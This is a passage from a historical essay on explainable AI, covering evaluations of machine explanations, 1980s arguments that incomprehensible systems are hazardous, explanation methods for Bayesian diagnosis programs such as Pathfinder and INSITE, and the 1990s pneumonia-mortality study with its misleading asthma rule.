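Mueller and colleagues also had advice on how to test explanations:

- Measure how well the person and the AI perform together, and not only how well each performs alone.
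- Have users predict what the AI will decide, then interview them, to find out what they think it is doing.
- Give users tasks such as finding bugs or spotting odd cases, which let them explore the system's limits.
- Report the participants, instructions, procedures and control conditions in as much detail as experimental psychologists do.

The second and third of these tests could have exposed a misleading account like the one about humming motors.

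Mueller and colleagues warned in their review that the new research might repeat old failures. Like the first expert-system builders, many researchers were trying to make a system's inner workings visible. But experts had given MYCIN's builders much of its knowledge in words, and a neural network contains nothing comparable. Mueller's team therefore thought it might be hard to match even the explanations that people had judged inadequate in the early 1980s. They also expected the old complaints about the wrong level of detail and nonsensical language to return. They saw one advantage in the much better graphics, animation and video that researchers now had.

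Clancey, who co-wrote the review, expanded on the criticism in a talk to human-factors specialists in October 2019. What counts as an explainable model depends on what the person is doing, which Clancey thought the programme's first phase had not considered. Someone who must act within seconds and someone who has weeks to plan need different things. Clancey argued that explanation is "not just a module" and must be designed into the whole system of work, including the roles of the other people involved. Clancey had learned much the same lesson from GUIDON, when an explanation facility made for doctors turned out to be of little use to students.

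Clancey's sharpest example was the Boeing 737 Max 8, an airliner that had crashed after its makers added new automation to an existing design. Clancey said that an explanation module would not have prevented the crashes. He blamed inadequate methods of design, certification and training, and recommended simulating how people and automated systems interact before anyone depends on them. This is an expert's judgement about one aircraft, but it identifies a limit of every trial described here. Each one tested whether an explanation helped the user of a finished system, when the user may be the wrong person to rely on.

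Clancey added a note saying that the talk was meant to give context for DARPA's programme, not to criticise it. So the veterans' complaint came partly from inside the programme, and it was milder than a charge that nobody had learned anything.

### The evidence in 2026

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) averages the results of 33 studies of learned models, drawn from 27 articles. In all of them, people made decisions that had right and wrong answers, such as choosing between two categories. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation.

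Haag measured the difference between groups in standard deviations, which makes experiments with different tasks comparable. If scores in an experiment had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 would mean that one group scored 5 points higher on average.

People who received both a prediction and an explanation from an AI did better than people who worked alone. The average effect was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76) across about 4,589 participants, though it varied widely between studies. This effect includes the benefit of getting the AI's prediction, so it does not measure the benefit of explanations alone.

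To isolate the effect of explanations, 7,706 participants were compared by whether they saw a prediction with an explanation or only the prediction. Explanations improved decisions by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is less than one extra correct decision in a hundred.

Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study for its risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment of participants to groups or selective reporting of results. The effect of adding an explanation was larger in the weaker studies:

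| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| High | 0.28 | below 0.01 |
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.02 |

When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the average fell to 0.07 and the confidence interval included zero. The best current estimate is therefore that explanations of an AI's prediction improve people's accuracy slightly or not at all. Haag found no sign that researchers had withheld unfavourable results.

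Haag found no significant difference between explanations that show which inputs influenced a prediction, ones that show what would have to change for the prediction to be different, and ones that give similar examples. This is compatible with Ye and Johnson's finding that justifications worked best, because none of Haag's three types is a justification in XPLAIN's sense. Telling a doctor that the patient's calcium level strongly influenced a prediction, for example, is closer to a rule trace, since it leaves out why calcium matters. The modern trials have mostly tested the kind of explanation that Clancey and Swartout were already trying to improve on around 1980.

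A small average effect on accuracy can also hide large effects on reliance. If explanations persuade the assistant in the pump shop to follow the program in ten more of the disagreements, and the program is right in five of them, the assistant's score does not change. The assistant corrects five mistakes but also gives up five correct judgements to follow wrong recommendations. Haag counted correct decisions, so a result like this would appear as no effect. Experiments that examined reliance directly have produced conflicting results. In some, explanations helped people detect inaccurate outputs, and in others they led people to rely on the AI too much.

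Much of the research Haag found still cannot answer these questions. Haag excluded 101 articles because they did not measure how well people performed the task. Another 82 had no suitable control group, years after Mueller and colleagues had asked for better reporting of such details. Haag also excluded 15 articles in which participants had to predict what a model would do. This was reasonable for a study of decisions, but the average therefore omits the test that Mueller and colleagues considered promising for finding out whether people understand a system.

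The result also applies only to decisions with a few fixed options, and to explanations that highlight inputs, alter them or show examples. A language model can answer an open question with several paragraphs of argument, and a user can ask it to continue. Such an exchange is closer to the dialogue that the Explainable Expert Systems group wanted than to anything in Haag's sample, and it can make a wrong answer more convincing. An average from simpler explanations is weak evidence of how often people would notice such an error.

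## Incomprehensible machines as a hazard: the argument of the 1980s

The builders of explanation facilities mostly wanted people to accept, repair and learn from expert systems. Other researchers in the same years argued that programs nobody understands are dangerous. One was Ronni Rosenberg, a master's student at MIT, where Swartout was doing the work that led to XPLAIN. Rosenberg (1980) argued in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* that people who cannot understand a computer system have to trust it, and that they were already doing so where the effects could be irreversible.

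Rosenberg's supervisor was Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation, and had since become a leading critic of his own field. The thesis draws heavily on Weizenbaum's work, but Rosenberg found that ordinary computer scientists recognised the problem too. Many named an incomprehensible system they knew, often a large operating system.

### What makes a system incomprehensible

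Rosenberg counts the people who design, maintain and use a computer system as part of it, and says that whether the system is comprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and why. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

Rosenberg thought it was seldom practical to understand a system by tracing how it produced its output, because the people who rely on a computer rarely have time to check it. A better way is to have a theory of what the system should do. Most users of MACSYMA, a large program for solving mathematical problems, knew nothing about its code but could recognise a wrong answer because they knew calculus. Rosenberg also gives the example of DENDRAL, which applied an established theory of how to identify chemicals from their fragments.

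DENDRAL was an early expert system from Stanford, so Rosenberg did not consider all such programs incomprehensible. But Rosenberg's test is harder to pass than MYCIN's, because a rule trace tells users what the program did, whereas Rosenberg wanted them to have independent grounds for saying it had gone wrong. MYCIN would probably have done poorly, since its rules left out most of the medical causes. XPLAIN's causal model comes closer to giving users those grounds.

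Most large systems had no such theory behind them. Programmers patched faults hastily because managers wanted to save time and money, and users wanted the system running again. The designers moved on to other projects. Rosenberg quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on the result: a programmer who has lost track of the details begins to hope instead of know, and watches the program as if it were a person whose behaviour is uncertain.

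A system can also be incomprehensible because nobody understood the original task. When Bank of America computerised in the late 1960s, its designers found that no complete set of rules governed the bank's work. Staff had dealt with unusual customers case by case. The designers had to write rules for the computer, and the bank began to make different decisions. A customer could have read the whole program without learning why the old exceptions had disappeared.

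### What could go wrong

The most direct hazard in the thesis is that people come to depend on output they cannot check. Rosenberg worried especially about military command systems and air traffic control, and thought that reliability good enough for academic work might be unacceptable there. Faults were also hard to correct safely, because changing a poorly understood system could have effects nobody had predicted.

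A second hazard is the loss of responsibility. A system that has grown through years of patches by different teams has no identifiable authors. Its users defer to it, and its programmers can point to the instructions they were given. In Weizenbaum's words, "responsibility has altogether evaporated". MYCIN's builders had assumed, by contrast, that the physician remained responsible and so needed reasons for the system's advice.

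Rosenberg also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek our goals unless its designers foresee every step of the process. The warning is close to a central worry in AI safety today. Rosenberg uses it to argue that people who depend on a system they don't understand may not notice that its goals differ from theirs.

The thesis explains how such systems come about better than it shows how much harm they do. Its most detailed case, the bank, involves lost flexibility but no injuries, and much of the rest is argument and quotation from other critics. The thesis makes a good case that the hazard was plausible, but it does not show how often incomprehensibility, rather than ordinary bugs, caused accidents.

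### Why Rosenberg doubted technical remedies

The most ambitious technical remedy at the time was program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Usually, a programmer attaches statements to key points in the code, such as "the dose is still above zero here". A proof then shows that if one statement holds, the next will hold when the program reaches it.

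Rosenberg thought this useful for finding errors but had two main objections to relying on it. A proof can show only that the program matches its specification, which may not express what people wanted. A machine-generated proof may also be longer and harder to read than the program, so a program could be proved correct and still be incomprehensible to its users, who would have to take the proof on trust too.

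The other remedies were mostly changes in how people worked. Programmers should show one another their code and stop treating it as a personal possession. Managers should refuse to patch a system between tested releases. Designers should tell users where a system falls short of its specification, and everyone who deals with a system should be able to get information about it. Rosenberg also asked whether programmers might be sued or jailed for unacceptable systems, and wanted people to consider whether a task needed a computer.

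These remedies do not include explanation facilities, although MYCIN had been answering WHY and HOW questions for several years. Rosenberg was writing mainly about banks, government records and military systems, whose code contained nothing as readable as MYCIN's rules. The thesis also treats incomprehensibility as a human problem that engineering alone could not solve, so Rosenberg may have seen a program that explains itself as one more technical fix.

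### Correct, and beyond its operators

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, made an argument that bore more directly on expert systems. In 1983 he and the chess researcher Danny Kopec wrote a report for the European Commission, *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts: Dangers and Remedies*. They were concerned that a program may represent a problem in a form that the people in charge of it cannot follow. This is dangerous even if the program is correct, because those people may have to step in.

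Chess provided a harmless example of a machine whose correct play baffled an expert. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a computer work out perfect play for every position with a king and queen against a king and rook. Experts regarded this endgame as a routine win for the queen. The American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat the computer's defence within 50 moves, but he failed because it defended in ways that strong players did not expect. After studying its play, he tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

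A trace of that program would have been faithful but almost useless. The table contained no reasons, so the trace could show only that the computer had looked up the position and found the best move.

Michie called what was missing the "human window". People can remember only a limited number of facts and do only a limited amount of calculation in their heads. A program can fall outside the window by storing too much, as Thompson's table did, or by calculating too much, as a chess program does when it searches millions of positions. A program inside the window uses few enough rules and short enough chains of reasoning for a person to follow and check.

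In a power station the same mismatch would matter more. Suppose a control program closes a valve and the operator doesn't know why. The program may have detected a fault that the operator missed, or a broken sensor may have given it a false reading. An operator who can't follow the program's reasoning has to guess, and could override a correct action or let a mistake continue. Proving the program correct doesn't rule out such a mistake, because the proof assumes that the sensors work and that the designers anticipated the situation.

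In control engineering, Bainbridge (1983) similarly argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The usual approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so the operator must take over when the plant is hardest to understand.

There are two good objections to Michie's argument. If operators usually make things worse when they intervene, removing them might be safer than making the program readable. Keeping a program inside the human window may also reduce its performance. For example, a short set of rules for queen against rook might play worse than the full table. The argument is therefore strongest where people will remain in charge whatever the designers prefer, and where the program will face situations its designers did not foresee.

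### Three grades of machine learning

Michie's remedy was to have computers learn rules that people could read. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) argues that asking experts for their rules instead often fails, because a practised skill becomes automatic and its owner can no longer describe it. He calls this the "blind spot" of the people who built expert systems, and says that any standard psychology textbook would have warned them. Clancey had met the same difficulty with physicians who could not justify rules they followed.

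A computer could instead work out rules that reproduced an expert's past decisions, a method known as rule induction. Michie reports that a company called Brainware had used it to build an expert system of more than 30,000 rules for Siemens, and that such projects routinely produced over 100 lines of installed code per programmer per day. These figures come from an enthusiast and measure productivity. Nobody could hold 30,000 rules in mind, so learning rules from examples does not by itself keep a program inside the human window.

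Michie describes induction as putting experts' inarticulate thought processes into words, but rules that reproduce an expert's decisions may not be the ones the expert's brain uses. They do faithfully explain the program, because the program runs on them, and that matters more to an operator who has to decide whether to trust it.

In 1988 Michie distinguished three grades of machine learning. Suppose the pump shop gives a program 500 old complaints, each with the fault a repairer found.

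- **Weak:** the program uses the examples to get better at diagnosing new complaints.
- **Strong:** it also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as if-then rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** people can also use what it states. In the version that later researchers tested, an assistant who reads the rules must diagnose pumps better than one who has only studied the same 500 complaints.

A neural network that only predicts faults meets the weak standard, and a program that prints thousands of unreadable rules meets the strong one. The ultra-strong standard is the one that matters to an operator, because it tests what a person can do after learning from the program. It is also stricter than the surveys and satisfaction ratings that researchers used to judge explanation facilities.

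### An argument that few people answered

Michie was better placed than Rosenberg to influence the builders of expert systems. His *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* defines an expert system as a knowledge-based source of advice and explanation, so a program that gave excellent advice but could not explain it would not qualify. But the American builders already had their own reasons for wanting explanation, and the purposes they published for it show little sign of the hazard argument. That was true even of the Ohio State group, which worked on a system to advise nuclear power plant operators.

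Michie kept working on the problem. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports on a project, lasting just over two years, about representing human concepts in machines. *Machine Intelligibility and the Duality Principle* (1996), which Michie wrote with Stephen Muggleton, proposes that any software that interacts with people should have two layers. The lower layer carries out the task, and the upper layer states knowledge in a form that people can question while the program runs. The upper layer is meant to be a "window" into the program, but people could safely rely on it only if the two layers always agreed.

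Meanwhile the field was settling on accuracy as its standard. *Learning concepts from data* (Michie, 1998) describes data miners who used statistical methods, neural networks and other techniques to find patterns, then judged the results by their accuracy on new data. Muggleton and colleagues later explained that Michie had wanted to judge machine learning by both accuracy and comprehensibility, but only accuracy was easy to measure. Definitions from the 1990s therefore tended to leave comprehensibility out, which favoured statistical methods.

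This fits the claim that safety concerns were dropped better than anything in the history of MYCIN or XPLAIN does. Michie had named a danger and proposed a standard to reduce it, and the field adopted a different standard that did not address the danger. But Muggleton's account is not neutral, because he was Michie's collaborator and shared his views. He also gives a cause other than success, which is that comprehensibility lost out because researchers had no agreed way to score it. They mostly worked on other things, without having shown that Michie was wrong about operators.

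### Testing the strongest grade

Thirty years after Michie defined the ultra-strong standard, Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested it on people in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). To make comprehensibility measurable, they defined it as how well people can apply a program after reading it.

Their first experiment compared versions of logic programs, which consist of facts and rules. Some versions used an invented intermediate concept, which can shorten a program just as using "parent" shortens a definition of "grandparent". How well people understood a program depended on its complexity and on whether it contained concepts with meaningless names. This is a practical problem for machine learning, because a computer can invent a useful concept without having a name for it that people would understand.

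In the second experiment, a learning program called Metagol worked out a rule about how things were related. Participants could not discover the rule from examples alone, but they applied it correctly when they were given Metagol's version. On this task the program met Michie's highest standard, since it taught people something they had failed to learn from the data.

This result is more encouraging than Haag's average for explanations of individual predictions. That may be because participants in this experiment got a complete rule they could apply themselves, whereas most of those in Haag's studies got a comment on one prediction. But the rule was short and correct, and nobody had to decide whether to overrule a machine.

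In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues looked for both harm and benefit from machine explanations. They taught people noughts and crosses disguised as another game, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Some learned by themselves, and others also received explanations drawn from a strategy that a computer had learned.

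The researchers predicted that an explanation would help only within a "cognitive window", meaning that the strategy was simple enough for a person to learn and took less mental effort to follow than working out the move from basic knowledge. Explanations within this window led to significantly better play than learning alone, while those outside it led to significantly worse play.

The harmful explanations were too demanding for the people reading them. They did not mislead people about the game, since they came from a strategy the computer had successfully learned. A program that meets only Michie's strong standard, by printing its rules, could therefore leave its operators worse off than if it had printed nothing. Playing noughts and crosses is very different from working in a control room, but an operator with two minutes to act has even less attention to spare than someone learning a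 game.

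## Bayesian diagnosis programs: explaining probabilities

Statistical diagnosis programs were in use before expert systems declined. In 1971, before MYCIN's builders published anything about it, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds were running one alongside the doctors on a surgical unit, for patients who arrived with sudden abdominal pain. An inflamed appendix can burst if surgeons wait too long, but deciding too quickly can lead to a needless operation.

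For each of 304 patients, the team gave the computer the facts that the registrar, a mid-ranking hospital doctor, had gathered. The computer used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probabilities of seven diagnoses, and the team kept the results from the doctors. The computer's most probable diagnosis was right in 279 cases (91.8%). The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%), despite often examining the patient some hours later, when the signs were clearer. The surgeons performed more than 20 operations that found nothing wrong, and would have performed only six if they had always followed the computer.

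Doctors who used the system got a printout of probabilities, and de Dombal's group did not think they also needed reasons. The group argued that nobody speaks of a stethoscope making a diagnosis, and that a doctor is free to disregard what it seems to reveal. The comparison is limited, because a doctor who hears something odd can listen again, but a bare probability gives the doctor nothing to re-examine. Eight of the 304 patients had conditions outside the computer's seven, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, so it could only assign them probabilities for seven wrong diagnoses.

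*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of a diagnosis program in eight centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.6% before the computers were installed to 65.3% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of this improvement came from the probabilities. In Leeds, the doctors' own diagnoses had improved markedly during a longer trial and slipped back when it ended, so taking part may have made them more careful. Still, doctors used this program on thousands of patients, whereas MYCIN never entered routine use.

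Gorry had wanted programs to give reasons, but *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes criticisms from the early 1970s that were about accuracy. Critics said that the statistical programs covered unrealistically small fields and that their simplifying assumptions would cause serious errors in larger ones. Much later, some researchers on abdominal pain argued for replacing the Bayesian calculation with a "nearest neighbours" method, which compares a patient with the most similar earlier cases. They found it at least as accurate and preferred it because it was more accountable.

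### Adding up the evidence

The Leeds calculation was easier to explain than its printout suggested. It assumed conditional independence, meaning that once you know which disease a patient has, one finding tells you nothing about whether you will see another. Bayes' theorem then reduces to multiplication. Start with the odds of the disease before any findings (the prior odds), and multiply by a likelihood ratio for each finding. The ratio is the probability of the finding in patients with the disease, divided by its probability in patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

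log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(LR₁) + log(LR₂) + …

Each logarithm is called a weight of evidence. A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it, so a program can print the weights in two columns, like a balance sheet. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, who also worked on the eight-centre trial, and the physician Robin Knill-Jones used this layout in GLADYS, the Glasgow Dyspepsia System, which assessed patients with indigestion.

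In an invented case, one in ten patients at a clinic has an ulcer, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. One patient has pain at night (likelihood ratio 6), is young (0.5), and gets relief from antacids (3).

| Item | Ratio | Weight (log to base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1/9 | −0.954 |
| Pain at night | 6 | +0.778 |
| Young patient | 0.5 | −0.301 |
| Relief from antacids | 3 | +0.477 |
| **Total** | **1** | **0.000** |

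The posterior odds are even, a probability of 50%. A doctor can see at a glance that the night pain matters most and that the patient's age counts against an ulcer. The table is also a faithful explanation, because the program reached its answer by adding these numbers. Omitting any of them would make the total wrong, whereas RIETO's "Why?" button could leave out rules that opposed its plan.

Like a rule trace, the table contains no justifications, such as an explanation of why ulcers hurt at night. It also doesn't show when the independence assumption fails. If night pain and relief from antacids always occurred together, whether or not the patient had an ulcer, the second finding would add no information. The correct odds would then be 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, but the table would count the same evidence twice.

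### Why networks are harder to explain

Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, removed the need for such a sweeping assumption. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as a disease or a symptom, and arrows connect nodes that directly depend on one another. No path of arrows leads back to where it started. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its "parents", the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

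P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The program can use the network to work out the probability of any disease given what the doctor has observed. The arrows often run from causes to effects, which gives the network some of the causal knowledge that MYCIN lacked. However, a finding no longer has a fixed weight, which makes the program's conclusions difficult to explain.

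Heckerman and colleagues illustrate the problem with peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. Appendicitis and a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb) can each cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each cause has a probability of 10%, that they occur independently, and that either one always produces peritonitis, which has no other cause. A patient with peritonitis then has a 53% probability of appendicitis. If a scan reveals a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, that probability falls back to 10%, because the pregnancy already accounts for the peritonitis. Researchers call this "explaining away".

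A balance sheet for appendicitis now depends on the order in which the doctor enters the findings. If the peritonitis comes first, it multiplies the odds by ten, and the pregnancy then divides them by ten. If the pregnancy comes first, neither finding changes the odds. Both versions correctly describe the calculation and end at 10%, but they give opposite impressions of whether peritonitis matters. Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002), note the same dependence on order in a graphical balance sheet that David Madigan's group designed for networks.

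One remedy was to describe the pattern in words. Marek Druzdzel and Max Henrion replaced the network's numbers with plus and minus signs and generated sentences from them. For this patient, the explanation would be that pregnancy and appendicitis can each cause peritonitis, and that since the pregnancy explains it, there is no evidence for appendicitis. Most doctors could follow that. But when some findings raise a probability and others lower it, the signs alone often can't determine the net effect, and doctors most need help in those cases.

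Putting probabilities into words was also harder than it looked. In *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference* (1987), Elsaesser built an explanation facility for Bayesian calculations and found that it improved the understanding of people with no training in probability. Lacave and Díez describe a method of Elsaesser's that chose phrases by the ratio of the new probability to the old, so a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% would both be "a great deal more likely". A further experiment showed that people's choice of words depends more on the difference between the two probabilities.

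### Pathfinder: from rules to probabilities

Pathfinder, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983, helped pathologists identify diseases from lymph node samples. It covered more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features. A patient with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, could die untreated if a pathologist mistook the disease for mononucleosis (glandular fever).

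The first version used rules and ignored uncertainty. It frustrated the project's expert, Bharat Nathwani, because it worked through its rules in a fixed order and asked questions that could not separate the diseases still under consideration. The team then tried combining evidence with Dempster–Shafer theory, which satisfied Nathwani. When they later switched the program to a simple Bayesian calculation without telling him, he exclaimed after a few cases that it had become much more accurate. A formal study confirmed this, and found that the Bayesian method also agreed with the expert more often than MYCIN's certainty factors did. The team then built a network that accounted for the most important dependencies between features. It contained more than 14,000 probabilities, and its diagnoses were at least as accurate as Nathwani's.

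According to the claim that capability displaced explanation, the team should have stopped explaining at this point. Instead, they designed a new kind of explanation for the new method. When Pathfinder recommended looking for a feature, it could display a bar for each form the feature might take. The length and direction of the bar represented

log( P(value | disease 1, evidence so far) / P(value | disease 2, evidence so far) )

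Pathfinder used bars to show the weight of evidence for one leading diagnosis over another. In one case the leading candidates were early AIDS and a benign overgrowth of the lymph node, and Pathfinder recommended checking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. The bars showed that finding these cells would usually favour AIDS strongly, that their absence would slightly favour the benign condition, and that one particular arrangement of them would make no difference. The display also gave the cost of checking for them.

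Pathfinder's bars answered the question that MYCIN's users asked by typing WHY. In one respect the answer was better, because the bars showed how each possible observation would affect the diagnosis, whereas MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply. But users had to know something about probability, and the bars compared only two diseases, or two groups of diseases, at a time.

The team also adjusted the reasoning itself. *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy*, by Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, describes simplifying Pathfinder's strategy for choosing questions so that the program could justify its advice. Davis had expected explanation to require compromises like this one.

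Pathfinder gave probabilities but deliberately did not recommend a diagnosis. If a patient has a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, for example, the right decision depends on how the patient weighs harsh treatment against the risk of delay. Pathfinder's probabilities were easier to interpret than MYCIN's certainty factors, because those combined how likely a disease was with how dangerous it was.

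The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a commercial version, Intellipath, in 1988, and by 1992 about 200 pathologists were using it or related systems for other tissues.

### A controlled test of explanations

Henri Suermondt, a doctoral student at Stanford, tackled the harder task of explaining how evidence travels through a whole network. Suermondt's program, INSITE, worked in two stages. To find out which findings mattered, it left out one finding or a group of findings, recalculated the diagnosis and measured the change. Testing groups is important because two findings that duplicate each other will each look dispensable. INSITE measured the effect of evidence e on a diagnosis D by cross-entropy:

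H = Σ P(dᵢ | e) log( P(dᵢ | e) / P(dᵢ) )

The sum runs over the possible values of D and is zero if the evidence has changed nothing. INSITE then traced the paths through the network from the important findings to the diagnosis. It highlighted the paths that supported the result, shaded those that conflicted with it, and could also describe the paths in words. The main drawback was that computation grew exponentially with the size of the network.

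Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, tested INSITE with a network for problems in anaesthesia. One group used the network with explanations and a control group used it without them. The people in the first group diagnosed more accurately, were more confident in their conclusions and found the results clearer, and they were also more critical of the network.

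The last result is the most relevant to safety. Higher confidence alone might mean that the explanations had merely persuaded people, but persuasion would not make them more critical of the system. The design was also better than most from that period because both groups saw the same predictions, the comparison Haag needed decades later. But this was one experiment with one network, and judging by Haag's average, most explanations of predictions probably help much less.

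### Did rules explain themselves?

Defenders of rules could argue that a probability, unlike a rule, needs a second program to explain it. Strat and Lowrance (1989), in *Explaining evidential analyses*, call the ability to explain one of the most highly touted virtues of expert systems, and accept that it is fundamentally difficult to provide in programs that reason with numerical uncertainty. Developers of medical expert systems had generally rejected formal probability. Spiegelhalter (1987), in *Probabilistic Expert Systems in Medicine*, replied that a careful probabilistic approach could meet many of the practical demands on such systems.

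In his reply, Heckerman went further and showed that certainty factors can be read as likelihood ratios in another form. If a finding's ratio λ is at least 1, its factor is (λ − 1)/λ, so ratios of 6 and 3 become factors of 5/6 and 2/3. MYCIN's formula combines these into 17/18, which is the factor for a ratio of 18, or 6 times 3. MYCIN had therefore been multiplying likelihood ratios, and it relied on the same kind of independence assumption that critics had held against the early Bayesian programs, although its rules made the assumption harder to see.

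A rule that peritonitis suggests appendicitis, with a factor of .7, is easy to understand and usually sound. But in a patient with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, the rule still raises the probability of appendicitis. The trace describes this reasoning clearly and faithfully, but the reasoning is medically wrong. A doctor might spot the error, but nothing in the rule shows that its strength depends on what else could have caused the peritonitis.

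This reply shows that rules were less transparent than they looked, but not that networks were transparent. Lacave and Díez, who worked on Bayesian networks, concede that a network's reasoning is more foreign to people than rules that imitate an expert, and conclude that networks need explanation methods even more. The case for rules was therefore weak against a program like GLADYS, whose whole calculation fits in a short table, but much stronger against a network with 14,000 probabilities.

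### A small field that kept going

At Stanford, at least, explanation research followed the change from rules to probabilities, and some of the same people worked on both. Lawrence Fagan had helped evaluate MYCIN and was later among the founders of Pathfinder. In 1988 Fagan, Shortliffe and Curtis Langlotz published a method for generating explanations of advice based on decision theory, the approach that Gorry had found inadequate.

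In 2002 Lacave and Díez found only isolated proposals for explaining Bayesian networks, many of which nobody had built even as a prototype. None of the methods allowed a dialogue with the user, as the Explainable Expert Systems group's work had, or adapted to what the user knew, as Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype had in 1981. They judged that neither networks nor rule-based systems had an explanation method that satisfied end users. Two years later, Lacave and Díez repeated their verdict that most expert systems then in use gave worse explanations than MYCIN. That verdict covered both rule-based systems and networks, so the change to probability cannot be the whole reason explanations were worse.

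The work was of some use to people building networks. Elvira, a Spanish program for building them, coloured each arrow to show whether the cause made the effect more or less likely, and its explanations helped to debug HEPAR-II, a medical network. Research continued into the 2020s, when researchers adopted the vocabulary of explainable AI (XAI) and began to study explanations of decisions as well as of models, reasoning and evidence. The methods remain mostly ad hoc, and are less well organised than those for other kinds of AI.

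Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* points out that a Bayesian network of the kind Pearl envisaged could support a conclusion with a chain of meaningful relationships, because human experts had defined them. INSITE could highlight a path from a symptom to a disease because every node along it had a name. Many later statistical models lacked this advantage, since the adjustable weights in models trained on large amounts of data have no documented connection to particular pieces of knowledge.

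## Neural networks in the 1990s: the pneumonia study and rule extraction

In the mid-1990s, a team based in Pittsburgh trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Low-risk patients could recover at home, which is cheaper and more comfortable, but the team had to avoid sending home anyone who needed a hospital. The team also trained readable models for the same task, and one of them produced a rule that suggested the network could be dangerous to use.

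### Eight ways to predict a death

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adult pneumonia patients at 78 American hospitals. Each record contained 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The team built its models from 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

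The pneumonia study compared eight methods. One was logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight and adds up the weights, much as the Glasgow balance sheet for indigestion did. The others were a rule learner, a simple Bayesian calculation like the one in Leeds, two methods based on Bayesian networks, a nearest-neighbours method, a type of decision tree and the neural network. The network had about 600 weights, none of which stood for anything a doctor would recognise.

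Predicting survival for every patient would have been right about 89% of the time, so accuracy was a poor measure. Instead, the team used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then measured the error rate as the share of them who had died. With about 30% of the patients selected, every model had an error rate below 1.5%. For selections of 10% to 60% of the patients, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. A one-point difference could matter when error rates are this low, but the team calculated that showing a real difference between logistic regression and another model would usually require hundreds of thousands of patients.

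The models differed much more in size. One needed only nine facts and ten numbers, so a doctor could have used it on paper. Cooper and colleagues call the neural network a black box and count this as a weakness, because it is hard to inspect what a network has learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the data. But they do not report that anyone rejected the network, and they mention asthma only in their lists of variables.

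### The asthma rule

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner, which was penalized far more for a death among "low-risk" patients than for a needless admission. When the penalty for a death was 30 times as large, the program labelled 1,521 test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died. That was the 1% death rate the project's clinicians wanted, although the program classified only 45% of all patients correctly. The published example rules look sensible, such as one that assigns a low risk to patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level.

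The asthma rule is not among them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later made it widely known. Rich Caruana had worked on the neural network in the 1990s. According to the paper, the rule learner produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die than other patients.

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls taking the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them aggressively, often in intensive care, and the treatment works so well that fewer of them die.

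The rule therefore fit the data but was wrong for deciding whom to admit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. The records would show only the 5%, because every patient in them was in hospital. A model trained on those records would recommend sending home the people who most needed to stay. Cooper and colleagues had explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and that assumption fails here. They knew that a trial sending patients home at random would give better data but would be unethical.

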